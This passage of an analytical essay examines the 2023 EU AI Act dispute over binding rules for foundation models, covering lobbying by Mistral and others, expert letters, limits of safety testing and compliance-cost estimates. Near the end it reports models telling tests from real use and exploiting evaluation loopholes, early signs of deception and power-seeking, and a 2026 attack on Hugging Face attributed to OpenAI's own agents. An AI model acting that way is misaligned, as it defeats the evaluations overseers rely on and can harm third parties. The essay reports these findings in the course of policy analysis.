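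Many of the signatories did not make foundation models. RTÉ lists executives from the telecoms company Cellnex, the software company Mirakl and the bank Berenberg. Such downstream companies signed even though duties for model providers would have given them better information and taken some of the responsibility off them. O's explanation, in a LinkedIn post quoted by The Innovator, was that strict rules would probably keep European companies from using models as good as those of their foreign competitors. A bank that expects to lose access to the best models can reasonably prefer a badly documented model to none, but this argument depends on a prediction about what providers would do.

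LeCun's signature also showed that the leading researchers in the field disagreed, because Bengio and Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winners, supported binding rules.

### Is a foundation model like a programming language?

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French start-up Mistral AI, gave the best-known illustration of the principle in a statement on 16 November 2023, two days before the joint paper (reproduced in Willison (2023)). He described a foundation model as an engine and wrote that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". He compared it to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but the law bans the malware rather than the language, and companies make their networks more secure. A language model, he argued, is a tool for programming computers at a higher level of abstraction than C, and nothing in its behaviour justifies treating it differently.

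The comparison holds in several ways. Neither C nor a model does anything until somebody runs it. The designers of C could not have listed all the programs that people would write in it, just as OpenAI cannot list all the uses of GPT-4, and it would make no sense to hold either of them responsible for every product. C even lets a program write to memory it should not touch, which has caused security holes in a great deal of software. Governments have responded by advising programmers to use safer languages, but they have not banned C or regulated its design. So a defect that spreads from a shared tool to many products does not by itself prove that the law must regulate the tool.

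The comparison with C is weaker on what the tool contributes. Someone who wants to write malware in C has to know how malware works, because the computer only carries out the instructions the programmer writes. A foundation model can supply that knowledge. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reported that Mistral's first model, 7B, would give detailed instructions for making a bomb. Nobody at Mistral had to write those instructions, because a model picks up such abilities from its training data. C also has a published standard that defines what each command does, and anyone can check a compiler (the program that turns C code into machine instructions) against it. No such specification exists for what a foundation model can do. Bommasani and colleagues recount that GPT-3 could take on new tasks from a prompt alone, though nobody had trained it for that.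 A provider finds unplanned abilities like this by testing the finished model, so a duty to test makes sense for a model in a way that it does not for C.

The bomb example also shows that the provider's choices affect what happens later. According to Sifted, Meta's Llama, ChatGPT and Google's Bard all refused the same request. Mensch said Mistral's decision was "not a mistake". He thought it safest to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it what not to answer. He considered the application maker responsible for safe distribution and thought model companies should supply the tools for it.

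This division of labour works well when a company builds a customer service chatbot, because the company knows which topics the chatbot should avoid and has its own reasons to control it. It works badly when someone downloads the model to misuse it. Mistral published 7B's parameters, so such a person does not need an application maker and will not add the safeguards themselves. Existing law can still punish whoever builds a bomb, but there is no application maker on which the law could place a duty. Verfassungsblog (2023) raised the same concern about Mixtral 8x7B, a later Mistral model, while acknowledging that openly released models also reduce market concentration.

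Two points support Mensch here. Bomb instructions are also available in books and on websites, so 7B's answers were evidence of missing safeguards more than of a new danger. And people who have a model's parameters can remove its trained refusals by fine-tuning it. But if a model had a really dangerous ability, refusals would not be enough, and the provider's most effective precaution would be to test the model before deciding whether to release its parameters. Only the provider can do this, and rules on uses do not require it.

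Mensch's other comparison, to an engine, also partly weakens his case, because aviation authorities certify engines, although an aircraft engine has a single known job. In October 2023, Google asked negotiators to drop the extra duties for the most capable models. It compared those duties to examining how a car is produced instead of crash-testing it, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. This is a fair objection to rules about the training process, but it supports testing finished models.

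The C comparison is therefore a good argument against making providers answer for everything others build, but a poor one against requiring them to test a model and report the results. The three governments seem to have partly accepted this. They wrote that the risks lie in the application, yet they wanted model cards to cover bias and red-teaming, and codes of conduct to protect foundation models against abuse. These measures concern the model itself, whatever its use. Their dispute with Parliament was partly about what duties providers should have, but more about whether the law should enforce them. Voss, in a post quoted by Meyer, said that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information, which was what Parliament wanted in the Act.

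### Lobbying and interests

O had a direct stake in the outcome. He was France's state secretary for digital affairs until May 2022. He became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a parliamentary inquiry. He was therefore advising Mistral when France turned against binding rules. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) described him as Mistral's main lobbyist, with "an outsized role" in the French position, and wrote that his shares had reportedly earned him €23 million.

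The same group wrote that France's High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) had barred O from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies after he left office. Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024) reported that the authority had confirmed opening a file on him, which does not establish that he broke any rule. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) shows what limits the authority sets, though it concerns a different company, an education business that O planned to found. The authority approved the plan on condition that O did not approach sitting ministers who had served alongside him, or his own former staff in public posts, for three years after they had stopped working together.

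Such conditions are hard to police. In February 2026 a member of the National Assembly mentioned, without giving a name, a former digital minister who had become a shareholder in a French AI company, as well as its adviser and lobbyist. Jean Maïa, the authority's president, answered that the case raised the question of whether the authority could enforce its conditions (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 37*, 2026).

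Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha also had unusually good access to policymakers for their size. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Mistral, with 22 employees, met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company was founded. President Macron invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the country's leadership announce a measure based on it the next. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Scholz and Wissing. The company argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate only the applications of AI models.

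American companies had made this argument earlier. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* quotes the minutes of a March 2023 meeting at which Microsoft asked the Commission to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". The joint paper used almost the same words eight months later. Corporate Europe Observatory also counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023: 84 with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

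Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and its numbers measure companies' access to officials rather than the effect of that access. The Commission did not write the joint paper, so the 97 meetings reveal little about why three national governments took their position. The similar wording is also weak evidence, because the Commission's 2021 draft had already focused on uses of AI. In October Microsoft argued for rules that focused only on the most capable models, a tier that the joint paper rejected a month later, so the governments did not follow the company in everything. The evidence about Aleph Alpha is more direct, since the company met the responsible ministers and the German government then took up its main argument. But a government that wants a national AI industry might have reached that position without much persuading.

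Mistral's relationship with Microsoft raised further suspicion. The two companies announced a partnership in February 2024, and Microsoft invested €15 million. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that they were already negotiating while Mistral was lobbying for looser rules in the name of European independence. Corporate Europe Observatory relays a journalist's report that many people involved in the Act had noticed American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing it for them. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The timing justified the question, but Mistral also had its own reasons to oppose the rules.

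None of this makes the case for exemption wrong. Anyone can judge Mensch's comparison with C on its merits, whether or not he owns shares in Mistral. Supporters of binding rules had interests too. Meyer noted that Europe's creative industries wanted to regulate foundation models largely because they wanted to know what data the providers had used. A change of mind doesn't prove bad faith either. As a minister in 2022, O said that "we need more regulation" of AI. In May 2023, by then at Mistral, O (2023) called for the United States and Europe to regulate generative AI within a common framework. Someone could hold both views and still think Article 28b was a bad rule.

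Interests matter more when outsiders have to take a claim on trust. O wrote that the rules for foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Whether that was true depended partly on Mistral's costs and plans, which the company knew much better than the governments it was lobbying. The final Act included binding duties for providers of general-purpose models, though milder ones than Parliament had wanted, and Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable" in an interview with Le Monde. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in March 2025 Mensch still thought the Act had been premature and too focused on technology, but described it as "in a workable state" and did not consider it Europe's biggest problem.

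## November 2023: the case for binding rules

The joint paper by France, Germany and Italy drew replies within days. By the end of November, researchers and campaign groups had published letters and articles asking the three governments to accept binding duties for foundation models. Bengio signed at least three of them.

### The letters and the op-ed

Critics gained a new example from events at OpenAI. On 17 November, the day before the joint paper, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was back, and two directors had lost their seats. In a letter to European leaders on 20 November, Marcus (2023) argued that Europe could not rely purely on companies to regulate AI when even their internal governance was so divided. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, told Reuters that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary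 leaders" (Fortune, 2023). The episode is weaker evidence than they suggested, because it shows how quickly a safeguard that a company has designed for itself can collapse, but not whether OpenAI would have broken a code of conduct monitored by a European authority.

Four longer documents set out the case in more detail:

- The letter for a tiered approach appeared in the week of 20 November. It supported the compromise that Spain was seeking, with the heaviest duties for a small number of large developers. Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Marcus and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, signed it.
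- AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), dated 26 November, is a letter to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the institute's president, Michelangelo Baracchi Bonvicini, signed it along with 16 others, most of them professors.
- An op-ed by 14 AI specialists appeared on Le Monde's website on 27 November. It is by Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe (2023) and 11 others, and its title translates as "Giving up an ambitious legal framework for artificial intelligence would weaken Europe's historic position".
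- The open letter to the German government came out at almost the same time. AIPressRoom's *Why does the EU AI Act hang in the balance?* puts it one day before the op-ed. Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Schaake and Marcus signed this letter too.

Marcus's *Give me compromise, or give me chaos* reproduces long passages from the tiered-approach letter and the German letter, which contain most of the safety arguments. The AI4People letter focuses on self-regulation. Its request for the Act "in its original form" can't be meant literally, because the original 2021 draft had no duties for models. The Turin law professor Ugo Pagallo, who co-signed the letter, was calling the finished Act a "legal monster" by 2025, a criticism compatible with wanting binding rules.

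This side also had organised backers. A spokesperson for the Future of Life Institute, which had lobbied for rules on foundation models since 2021, promoted the Le Monde op-ed to journalists. Control AI, a campaign group, published a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Davies reports in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that more than 80% wanted companies that create AI models to be legally liable for damage. The poll suggests that the public supported the critics, but wanting companies to be liable for damage is different from wanting them to have duties before they release a model.

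### Bengio's remark about European values

In his best-known statement from this dispute, Bengio said that exempting foundation models "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public". He added that it went against the spirit of making the AI Act in the first place. The earliest known source is a 1 December 2023 proposal by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which quotes him in a summary of the different camps. The quotation contains a bracketed insertion and an ellipsis, so his original statement was longer. It is unclear where he made it. The quotation is not in the Le Monde op-ed, although the op-ed makes the similar point that dropping the rules would be a retreat from the Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.

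Bengio was arguing that a law meant to protect the public would be inconsistent if it left out the most powerful form of the technology it regulates. But France, Germany and Italy had also put "European values" in the title of their paper, and their proposal would have kept the rules on uses. So his argument, like the obsolescence argument, is convincing only if some serious risks arise in the model itself. The letters gave several reasons to think they do.

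### What only the provider knows

According to the German letter, only the provider can comprehensively address the risks inherent in a foundation model, because nobody else has access to its training data, the design of its safeguards or its likely weaknesses. Severe risks that the provider does not reduce would therefore remain.

This assumes that downstream companies can't get the information without a law. In principle, the software firm in the recruitment example could demand it from OpenAI in their contract. Stanford CRFM doubts this would work, for two reasons. Providers often have far more bargaining power than their customers, so they can shape the contracts. And the Foundation Model Transparency Index of October 2023, which measured how much developers disclosed, had found that they withheld a great deal, so a small firm is unlikely to get the information from OpenAI by asking for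 it.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, supported the three governments in opposing rules for models. It argued, much as Microsoft had in 2022, that a model provider can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of other companies' applications. Many harms do depend on how a model is used.

But Bitkom described risks from the use of a model, while the German letter described risks from the model itself, so both can be right. The letter for a tiered approach seems to reflect this, since it calls for responsibility along the whole value chain, with each task assigned to whoever has the capacity to do it.

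### One flaw in many products

The same letter describes a foundation model as a possible "single point of failure" for thousands of applications. Many products could fail, and they may all fail in the same way. Suppose five employers use five unrelated recruitment tools, each with its own faults. An applicant whom one tool wrongly ranks last still has a reasonable chance with the other four. But if all five tools run on GPT-4 and have inherited the same bias, she may come last everywhere, and no single employer will see anything unusual.

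For this to happen, many products must depend on a few models, and the flaw must survive adaptation. The first condition was plausible in 2023 because large models were expensive to train. The second holds in some cases but not others. Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* claims that biased training data increases discriminatory output whatever product developers do. This is reasonable as a statement about the model's tendency, but goes too far if it means developers can do nothing. They can fine-tune the model on better examples, filter its answers or leave it out of the decision altogether.

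Opponents of rules for models also often compared a general-purpose model to a hammer, since no hammer design can stop someone from hitting another person with it. On this view, whether a flaw causes harm depends on how the model is used, so a flaw can spread to thousands of products and hurt people in only a few. The Future of Life Institute replied that limits on how companies develop and distribute a technology can reduce the damage it does even when people misuse it, and that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens.

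The reply works for dangerous instructions, where the output itself is harmful. It works less well for bias, which matters a great deal in recruitment but hardly at all when a model sorts holiday photographs. Even then, the provider can fix the flaw for every product built on the model at once, though a badly designed rule for the model would also affect them all.

### Flaws that cannot be repaired downstream

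Companies that build on a model can't fix some of its flaws. The letter for a tiered approach says these companies have neither the access nor the technical means to change the underlying model when they adapt it. A filter can block some of an unreliable model's bad answers, for example, but the model itself stays unreliable.

The argument also depends on the provider being able to find and repair such flaws. Bengio and colleagues partly weakened their own case when they wrote in Le Monde that foundation models are notoriously unreliable and that even their designers don't understand exactly how they work. If so, it is not obvious what a legal duty to make the models safe would achieve.

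Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, turn this doubt into the most serious objection to safety rules for models. They start with crash tests. Engineers know that a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds, because force equals mass times acceleration, so a gentler stop means a smaller force. Drug trials rely on similar knowledge of how a drug acts in different bodies. In both cases, a theory of cause and effect lets people extend results from a few tests to many untested situations.

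No such theory exists for deep learning, the technique behind foundation models. A model learns whatever patterns in the data help it with its training task, and nobody can list them. The paper illustrates this with a talking toy for children. A regulator writes a set of test requests, some dangerous and some harmless, and the toy refuses exactly the dangerous ones. But all the dangerous requests happened to contain the word "help", and the harmless ones did not. The toy may have learned to refuse only requests containing that word, in which case it will answer a child who asks for bomb instructions without using it. A larger test makes this kind of error less likely but can't rule it out. Mathematical proof is not a practical alternative, because even checking that a large language model will start every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, belongs to a class of problems for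 which nobody knows an efficient solution.

Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that people should supervise AI in all high-risk applications, and that users of low-risk ones should get clear warnings about possible failures. These rules govern how AI is used, so the proposal is closer to the three governments' position than to Bengio's.

However, the objection applies only to tests meant to prove that a model is safe. One bad answer is enough to show that a model is unsafe. If testers get a model to explain how to make a bomb, the provider can act on the problem, even though a hundred refusals would not have ruled it out. A law can require companies to look for dangerous abilities and report what they find, as long as nobody treats the result as proof of safety. The objection does count against the vaguer parts of Parliament's Article 28b, such as its demand for "appropriate" safety.

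### A consensus that any company can leave

The German letter argues against voluntary codes by pointing to rare but very large harms. It says that even a single unsafe model could endanger the public, so a "vulnerable consensus" among companies does not ensure people's safety.

A code that nine companies out of ten follow is useful against ordinary harms, since it probably prevents most of the damage. But if one model can cause a catastrophe, the company that doesn't follow the code matters more than the nine that do. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of keeping to a code, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep to it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Real companies watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, and this may make full compliance even less likely. As the AI4People Institute pointed out, self-regulation rewards companies that gamble on spending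 little on safety, at the expense of those that comply, and each company that abandons the code gives the others a reason to do the same.

The critics could also cite X, formerly Twitter, which had recently left the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation. The Commission could not stop it, as the Future of Life Institute noted. Developers were also making more voluntary promises about foundation models. At the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in early November 2023, several of them, including OpenAI and Mistral, had agreed to let selected governments test new models before release, according to CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University. A company could leave this agreement as easily as X had left the disinformation code.

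The same logic can be used against the AI Act. European law covers models that companies offer in Europe. It does not bind a developer that stays out of the European market, and if such a developer publishes its model's parameters, anyone can download them. If one unsafe model anywhere is enough to endanger people, a European law can't ensure their safety any more than a code can. Mensch told TIME that rules on applications would be "the only enforceable regulation". He had a point about models from developers with no business in Europe, because European authorities can at least regulate the companies that use those models there.

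Taken literally, the German letter argues for a worldwide agreement and supports the AI Act only to a degree. The op-ed asked for duties on providers whatever their nationality. A company can escape such duties only by giving up its European customers, which is much harder than withdrawing a signature. In 2023 the most capable models came from a small number of companies, most of which had good reasons to want those customers. Such rules protect well against carelessness by large providers, but poorly against a developer who does not care about the European market.

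### Companies that report on themselves

Under the three governments' proposal, model cards would have been the main source of information about a model. The Future of Life Institute objected that this would change very little. Researchers at Google had introduced model cards in 2019, and developers already used them widely. A card contains the developer's own assessment, which no one else checks, and describing a bias in the card doesn't remove it from the model.

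Others attacked the idea of self-regulation more generally. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) calls "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron. This slightly overstates the conflict, since German law requires doctors and lawyers to belong to professional chambers that write many of their own rules. But these chambers can punish their members, while the governments' proposal had no sanctions at first. Datenschutzkonferenz (2023), the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, singled out this absence when it described the plan.

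The AI4People Institute asked who would monitor the codes, how, and with what accountability. It expected each company or sector to write its own, leaving authorities with a patchwork that is hard to supervise. Companies would not know whether they might later be fined. If the codes failed, the EU would have to add direct rules after passing the Act, with less parliamentary debate. The European body that the three governments had in mind partly answered the question about monitoring, but their open-ended observation period did not reduce the uncertainty.

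The criticism of model cards rests on the assumption that the alternative would involve somebody independent. Bengio and colleagues wrote in Le Monde that Parliament's version would require independent experts to test models before release and regularly afterwards. But Article 28b of Parliament's text left the use of outside experts optional and relied mostly on the provider's own documentation. Unlike with model cards, the law would specify what the documentation had to contain, and an authority could punish a provider for leaving things out. That is a real advantage, but a smaller one than the op-ed suggested.

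Stanford CRFM went further in its proposed compromise. It would require providers of the most influential models to give approved outside auditors access to them, an idea it took from Spain's position. Auditors would find it as hard as everyone else to prove that a model is safe, but they would have less reason than the developer to stop looking for problems once the results were good.

### Documented harms and forecasts

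By November 2023, researchers had documented biased and unreliable output in foundation models, such as GPT-3's violent completions about Muslims. They had also shown that some models would provide dangerous information, such as the bomb instructions from Mistral's 7B, although this demonstrated an ability and not yet a harm. Much of the other harm under discussion was a forecast. The Le Monde op-ed warned of a "tsunami" of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents in the coming years. The German letter said that the safety of millions of people might be at stake. Marcus listed new bioweapons and "runaway AI, if it's really a thing". *A law for foundation models* cited experts who saw the first signs of deception and power-seeking in test results.

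Rules on how models are used can at least partly address bias in recruitment. But the arguments that most clearly supported regulating the model itself, especially the one about a single unsafe model, depended mainly on harms that had not happened yet.

The best source for checking these forecasts is a report on the state of the science that 28 countries agreed to support at Bletchley Park the same month. The British government asked Bengio to lead it, and an interim version appeared in May 2024. The 96 experts who contributed to the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, minor and major, about what general-purpose AI can do, how risky it is and how to reduce the risks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment in February 2026 with guidance from more than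 100 experts.

Bengio had taken a side in the dispute, and he chairs the reports and has final responsibility for them, so their independence is open to question. But France, Germany and Italy all have representatives on the advisory panel, and Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers. The reports also make no policy recommendations. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. It is therefore more useful for checking the 2023 forecasts than for the harms that were already known.

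The forecast was right about the direction of fraud. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI-generated content for scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent as well documented. But systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited, so nobody can say whether they amount to a tsunami. For disinformation, the report cites experiments in which AI-generated content could be as effective as content written by people. These experiments measure the content's effect on readers, but not how much of it circulates or how it affects elections.

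The evidence on cyberattacks has grown. According to security analyses by AI companies, criminals and groups with links to governments use AI tools to help with real attacks. A provider that runs its own model can see some of the misuse, while a downstream company sees only its own customers. This supports the German letter's point about what only providers know. But outsiders cannot easily check the companies' analyses.

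The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. In 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such weapons. The tests did not show that the models would help, but the inconclusive results still changed how the companies released them. This weakens the objection that testing is pointless if it can't establish safety. However, the companies took these precautions before the EU could enforce its rules for models, which supporters of self-regulation can fairly cite in their favor.

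Other findings make the objection about testing stronger than it was in 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. This behaviour is also relevant to the forecasts about deception and loss of control, though a model that behaves differently in a test is still far from a runaway AI. The report predates the incidents of summer 2026, including a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI attributed to its own agents.

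The critics behind the German letter had also predicted that self-regulation would fall "dramatically" short. Companies did more voluntarily than this might suggest. In 2025, 12 of them published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models. But a published framework doesn't show that a company follows it, and the company can rewrite it at any time. In early 2026, most risk management was still voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these practices legally required.

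## What each side said rules or exemption would cost

Opponents of binding rules argued that they would cost too much and that Europe would lose companies and investment. Supporters replied that an exemption would also have costs, which smaller firms would bear. Both sides claimed to be protecting small European companies, and both used numbers from the same 2021 study.

### The executives' letter of June 2023

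The best-known forecast is in the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* (2023), which Cédric O helped to organise against Article 28b. Its more than 150 signatories expected compliance costs and liability risks to drive innovative companies abroad and investors out of European AI, creating a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and the United States.

The letter contains no figures, not even a rough estimate of what Article 28b would cost a developer, although all three founders of Mistral signed it and could have provided one.

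Despite their warnings, the signatories wrote that a duty of care in development, labels on AI-generated content and safety tests before release "must be enforced". But they opposed writing the details into law. They wanted the law to set out broad principles, which an expert EU body would turn into requirements and keep up to date. This approach might be cheaper than Article 28b, but companies would find it harder to predict what the body would require. It is also stricter than the approach in the joint paper of November 2023, which included no sanctions at first.

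Georg Ringe, a law professor at the University of Hamburg, told Fortune that companies like Google have "an armada of lawyers" and would cope, but that start-ups might decide not to go ahead, or to go ahead outside Europe. This narrower claim is easier to defend than the letter's forecast, because some compliance costs are the same for a small company as for a large one. But it supports lighter duties for small developers, not an exemption for Google.

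### Where the €300,000 came from

The best-known cost estimate appeared on 23 November 2023, five days after the joint paper. DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023), signed by the heads of more than 30 industry associations, put the cost of the Act at "well over €300,000" for a company with 50 employees and one AI product. DigitalEurope attributed the figure to "the Commission's own data". ITPro's article on start-ups and foundation models, *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*, then repeated the figure as the Commission's.

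The data came from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which a Brussels think tank and two consultancies prepared for the Commission. The study estimated what a company would pay to bring one high-risk AI product to market. Most of the money would go on a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products.

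They started with detailed costs for a company of 100 employees and divided them into a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of staff:

total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (employees ÷ 100)

For a company without a quality management system, the fixed part was about €167,000 to €236,000 and the variable part about €97,000 to €166,000. Such a company with 50 employees would pay half the variable part, so its first-year total would be €216,000 to €319,000. A company that already has a quality management system would pay €159,000 to €202,000.

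DigitalEurope therefore took the top of the range for a company starting from nothing, and "well over" goes beyond that. By the study's figures, a company of this size would spend only about €10,000 to €28,000 on the product's own documentation and review. The rest would pay for the quality system, a similar system for information security, audits of both, and an employee to maintain them. A second product would cost much less than the first.

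The estimate could be too high or too low. Renda and colleagues took the costs from one expert on health software at Philips, so the figures reflect the medical device industry. Six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey considered these figures the most realistic. The estimate includes about €60,000 to €88,000 for outside audits and reviews, which the 2021 draft did not require for a product like the recruitment tool. But it leaves out legal advice, at €250 to €1,600 an hour, and the cost of a delayed launch. It also counts the company's own labour at €32 an hour, which most of the workshop's experts thought too low.

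These numbers were already in dispute in 2021, when the Center for Data Innovation, a US-based think tank, warned of costs of up to €400,000 for a small business. CEPS, the think tank that had led the study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the critics had probably added the highest set-up cost, €330,000, to a year's maintenance of €71,400. The full amount would apply only to a company that sold a high-risk system and had no quality system yet. Axel Voss (2022), the German MEP, calculated that such a cost would reduce the profit of an average small or medium-sized company by 40%, assuming a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%. On the same assumptions, annual maintenance would take about 7% of profit in later years.

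The European Commission's own impact assessment gave far lower figures. It put the one-off cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 per application, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. It left out the cost of setting up a quality system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff said most companies making AI systems already had one, so including it would be "misleading". That is plausible for a manufacturer of medical devices but less so for a young software company, and Renda and colleagues themselves expected small companies to be less likely to have a quality system. For the start-ups in DigitalEurope's statement, the higher estimate is probably closer to the truth.

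However, the figure measures the cost of the duties on a company that sells a high-risk product, like the software firm in the recruitment example, and has little to do with foundation models. When Renda and colleagues did their work, nobody had proposed duties for model providers. Exempting OpenAI would not have reduced the software firm's €300,000 cost, yet DigitalEurope used the figure in a statement that supported limiting the duties on models to transparency.

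An exemption might even have raised the firm's costs. Renda and colleagues considered the case of a company that buys an AI system from a developer and builds it into a product. They concluded that it would be cheaper for the developer to have the system certified separately, because the developer might sell it to other customers too.

### Who would pay under an exemption

Supporters of binding rules built their economic case on this point. In a letter calling for a tiered approach, which Marcus reproduces, they expected the rules for the largest models to cover fewer than 20 developers worldwide, each with more than $100 million in capital. Thousands of European companies might use those models, and the supporters warned that these companies would become "liability magnets" if the developers had no duties.

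According to *A law for foundation models*, by the parliamentary adviser Kai Zenner, a downstream company that can't examine the developer's choices about data and design would risk a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for a fault it couldn't have found.

The number of developers looks about right. In its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), The Future Society, a think tank that favoured binding rules, counted only six companies with models trained with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Mistral was not one of them.

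Of the thousands of companies that use foundation models, only those with high-risk products would have expensive duties, and their number is hard to estimate. A firm that uses GPT-4 to write birthday poems has nothing to comply with, whoever is responsible for the model. CEPS assumed that about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, while an estimate cited by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance put the share as high as 58% under the original definition. An exemption could cost downstream companies almost six times as much under the higher estimate.

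The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies, disagreed with DigitalEurope about what those companies needed. Its 2022 paper, *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, opposed leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act. The Alliance's members could not afford to train such models themselves and depended on a handful of suppliers.

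In December 2023, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance welcomed the three governments' plan for start-ups and medium-sized developers in its paper *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*. But it wanted third parties to assess the large, dominant providers, a stricter requirement than Article 28b. Otherwise, it argued, these providers would pass the responsibility for compliance on to their customers. It proposed to identify the large providers by computing power, number of end users and number of business users.

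The Alliance also had its own interests, since most of its members would buy models from the companies it wanted to regulate. The rules would cost these members nothing directly, though they might face higher prices or a longer wait for new models. Stanford CRFM noted that DigitalEurope's members included developers of foundation models. The Alliance's position is still useful evidence that the €300,000 figure did not represent the views of all small companies.

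Supporters also expected compliance to bring in business. The Future Society argued that it improves a provider's reputation and helps win corporate customers, and the letter for a tiered approach said that rules would give smaller companies reason to trust the models they build on. Providers might still need a law to make them comply, because customers can't easily tell honest documentation from flattering documentation, and careful providers therefore gain little until somebody checks. That argument is reasonable, but nobody had estimated how much business compliance would bring in. The Future Society left the benefit out of its calculations, and according to evidence published by the UK government, most studies of AI regulation measure the cost of compliance but leave out consumers' trust.

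### Stanford's judgement, item by item

Stanford CRFM asked developers who complained about costs to say which requirements were expensive. It then gave its opinion on each disclosure in the compromise it had proposed for all foundation models.

It judged 13 of the 16 items in its proposed public report to have a "minimal cost". These include the model's name and size, its abilities and limitations, the computing power used to train it, its test results, and the countries where it is on sale. Developers already have most of this information. They track computing power because they pay for it, and they test their models to make business decisions. Registration in an EU database would also be cheap if it required only a digital form and no approval.

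The other three items are the sources of the training data, a summary of that data, and a list of risks with the measures taken against them. These would have "some cost." A developer should already know its data sources, but its lawyers may want to review the list of sources before publication because it could expose the company to liability.

These are informal expert judgements, with no amounts in euros. They cover technical work but not legal staff, a serious gap for the data items, where much of the work is legal. They count only the cost beyond what Stanford regarded as common practice, so a developer with poor records would pay more. They also apply to Stanford's own proposal, which required less of most developers than Article 28b did. Stanford said it could not confidently estimate the cost of the proposal's upper tier, which included outside audits and adversarial testing, but expected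 it to be small compared with the cost of building such models.

Paperwork may not be the main expense of listing data sources, since an author who finds her books on the list may sue the provider. The provider would see the lawsuit as a cost of the rule, while the author would see it as the rule's purpose, and estimates of compliance costs can't settle which of them is right.

### Compliance as a share of development cost

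The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b in euros. The compliance costs in this table are the sums of its separate estimates for testing and documentation.

| Model | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | about €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| GPT-4 | €457 million | about €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | about €1.4 million | 0.07% |

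For the smallest of these models, it assumed that five additional employees would spend three months on internal tests, which would cost about €362,500 at San Francisco salaries. An outside evaluation would cost about €101,000, and documentation and a quality management system €360,000. The last item relies on the 2021 estimates for downstream products. The cost of a quality system, which alarmed DigitalEurope, is large for a company with 50 employees but very small compared with the budget for GPT-4.

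The percentages depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full price of the hardware, such as 25,000 chips at $12,500 each for GPT-4, although the developer can reuse the chips for its next model. Using Zenner's figure of over $100 million for training GPT-4 instead raises the share to about 1%, which is still low.

The estimate also has two more important omissions. It covers finding and documenting a problem but not fixing it, and a developer that discovers a serious flaw may have to retrain the model or postpone its release. It also leaves out models below 10^24 FLOP, although Article 28b applied to foundation models of any size. Compliance costs fall much more slowly than development budgets as models get smaller. If a start-up spent €5 million on a model and had the same €0.8 million in compliance costs, compliance would add 16% to its spending. A small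 model would probably need less testing, but the quality system would cost about as much. The figures therefore support Ringe's concern about start-ups, even though they make the rules look cheap for OpenAI.

### One test or a thousand

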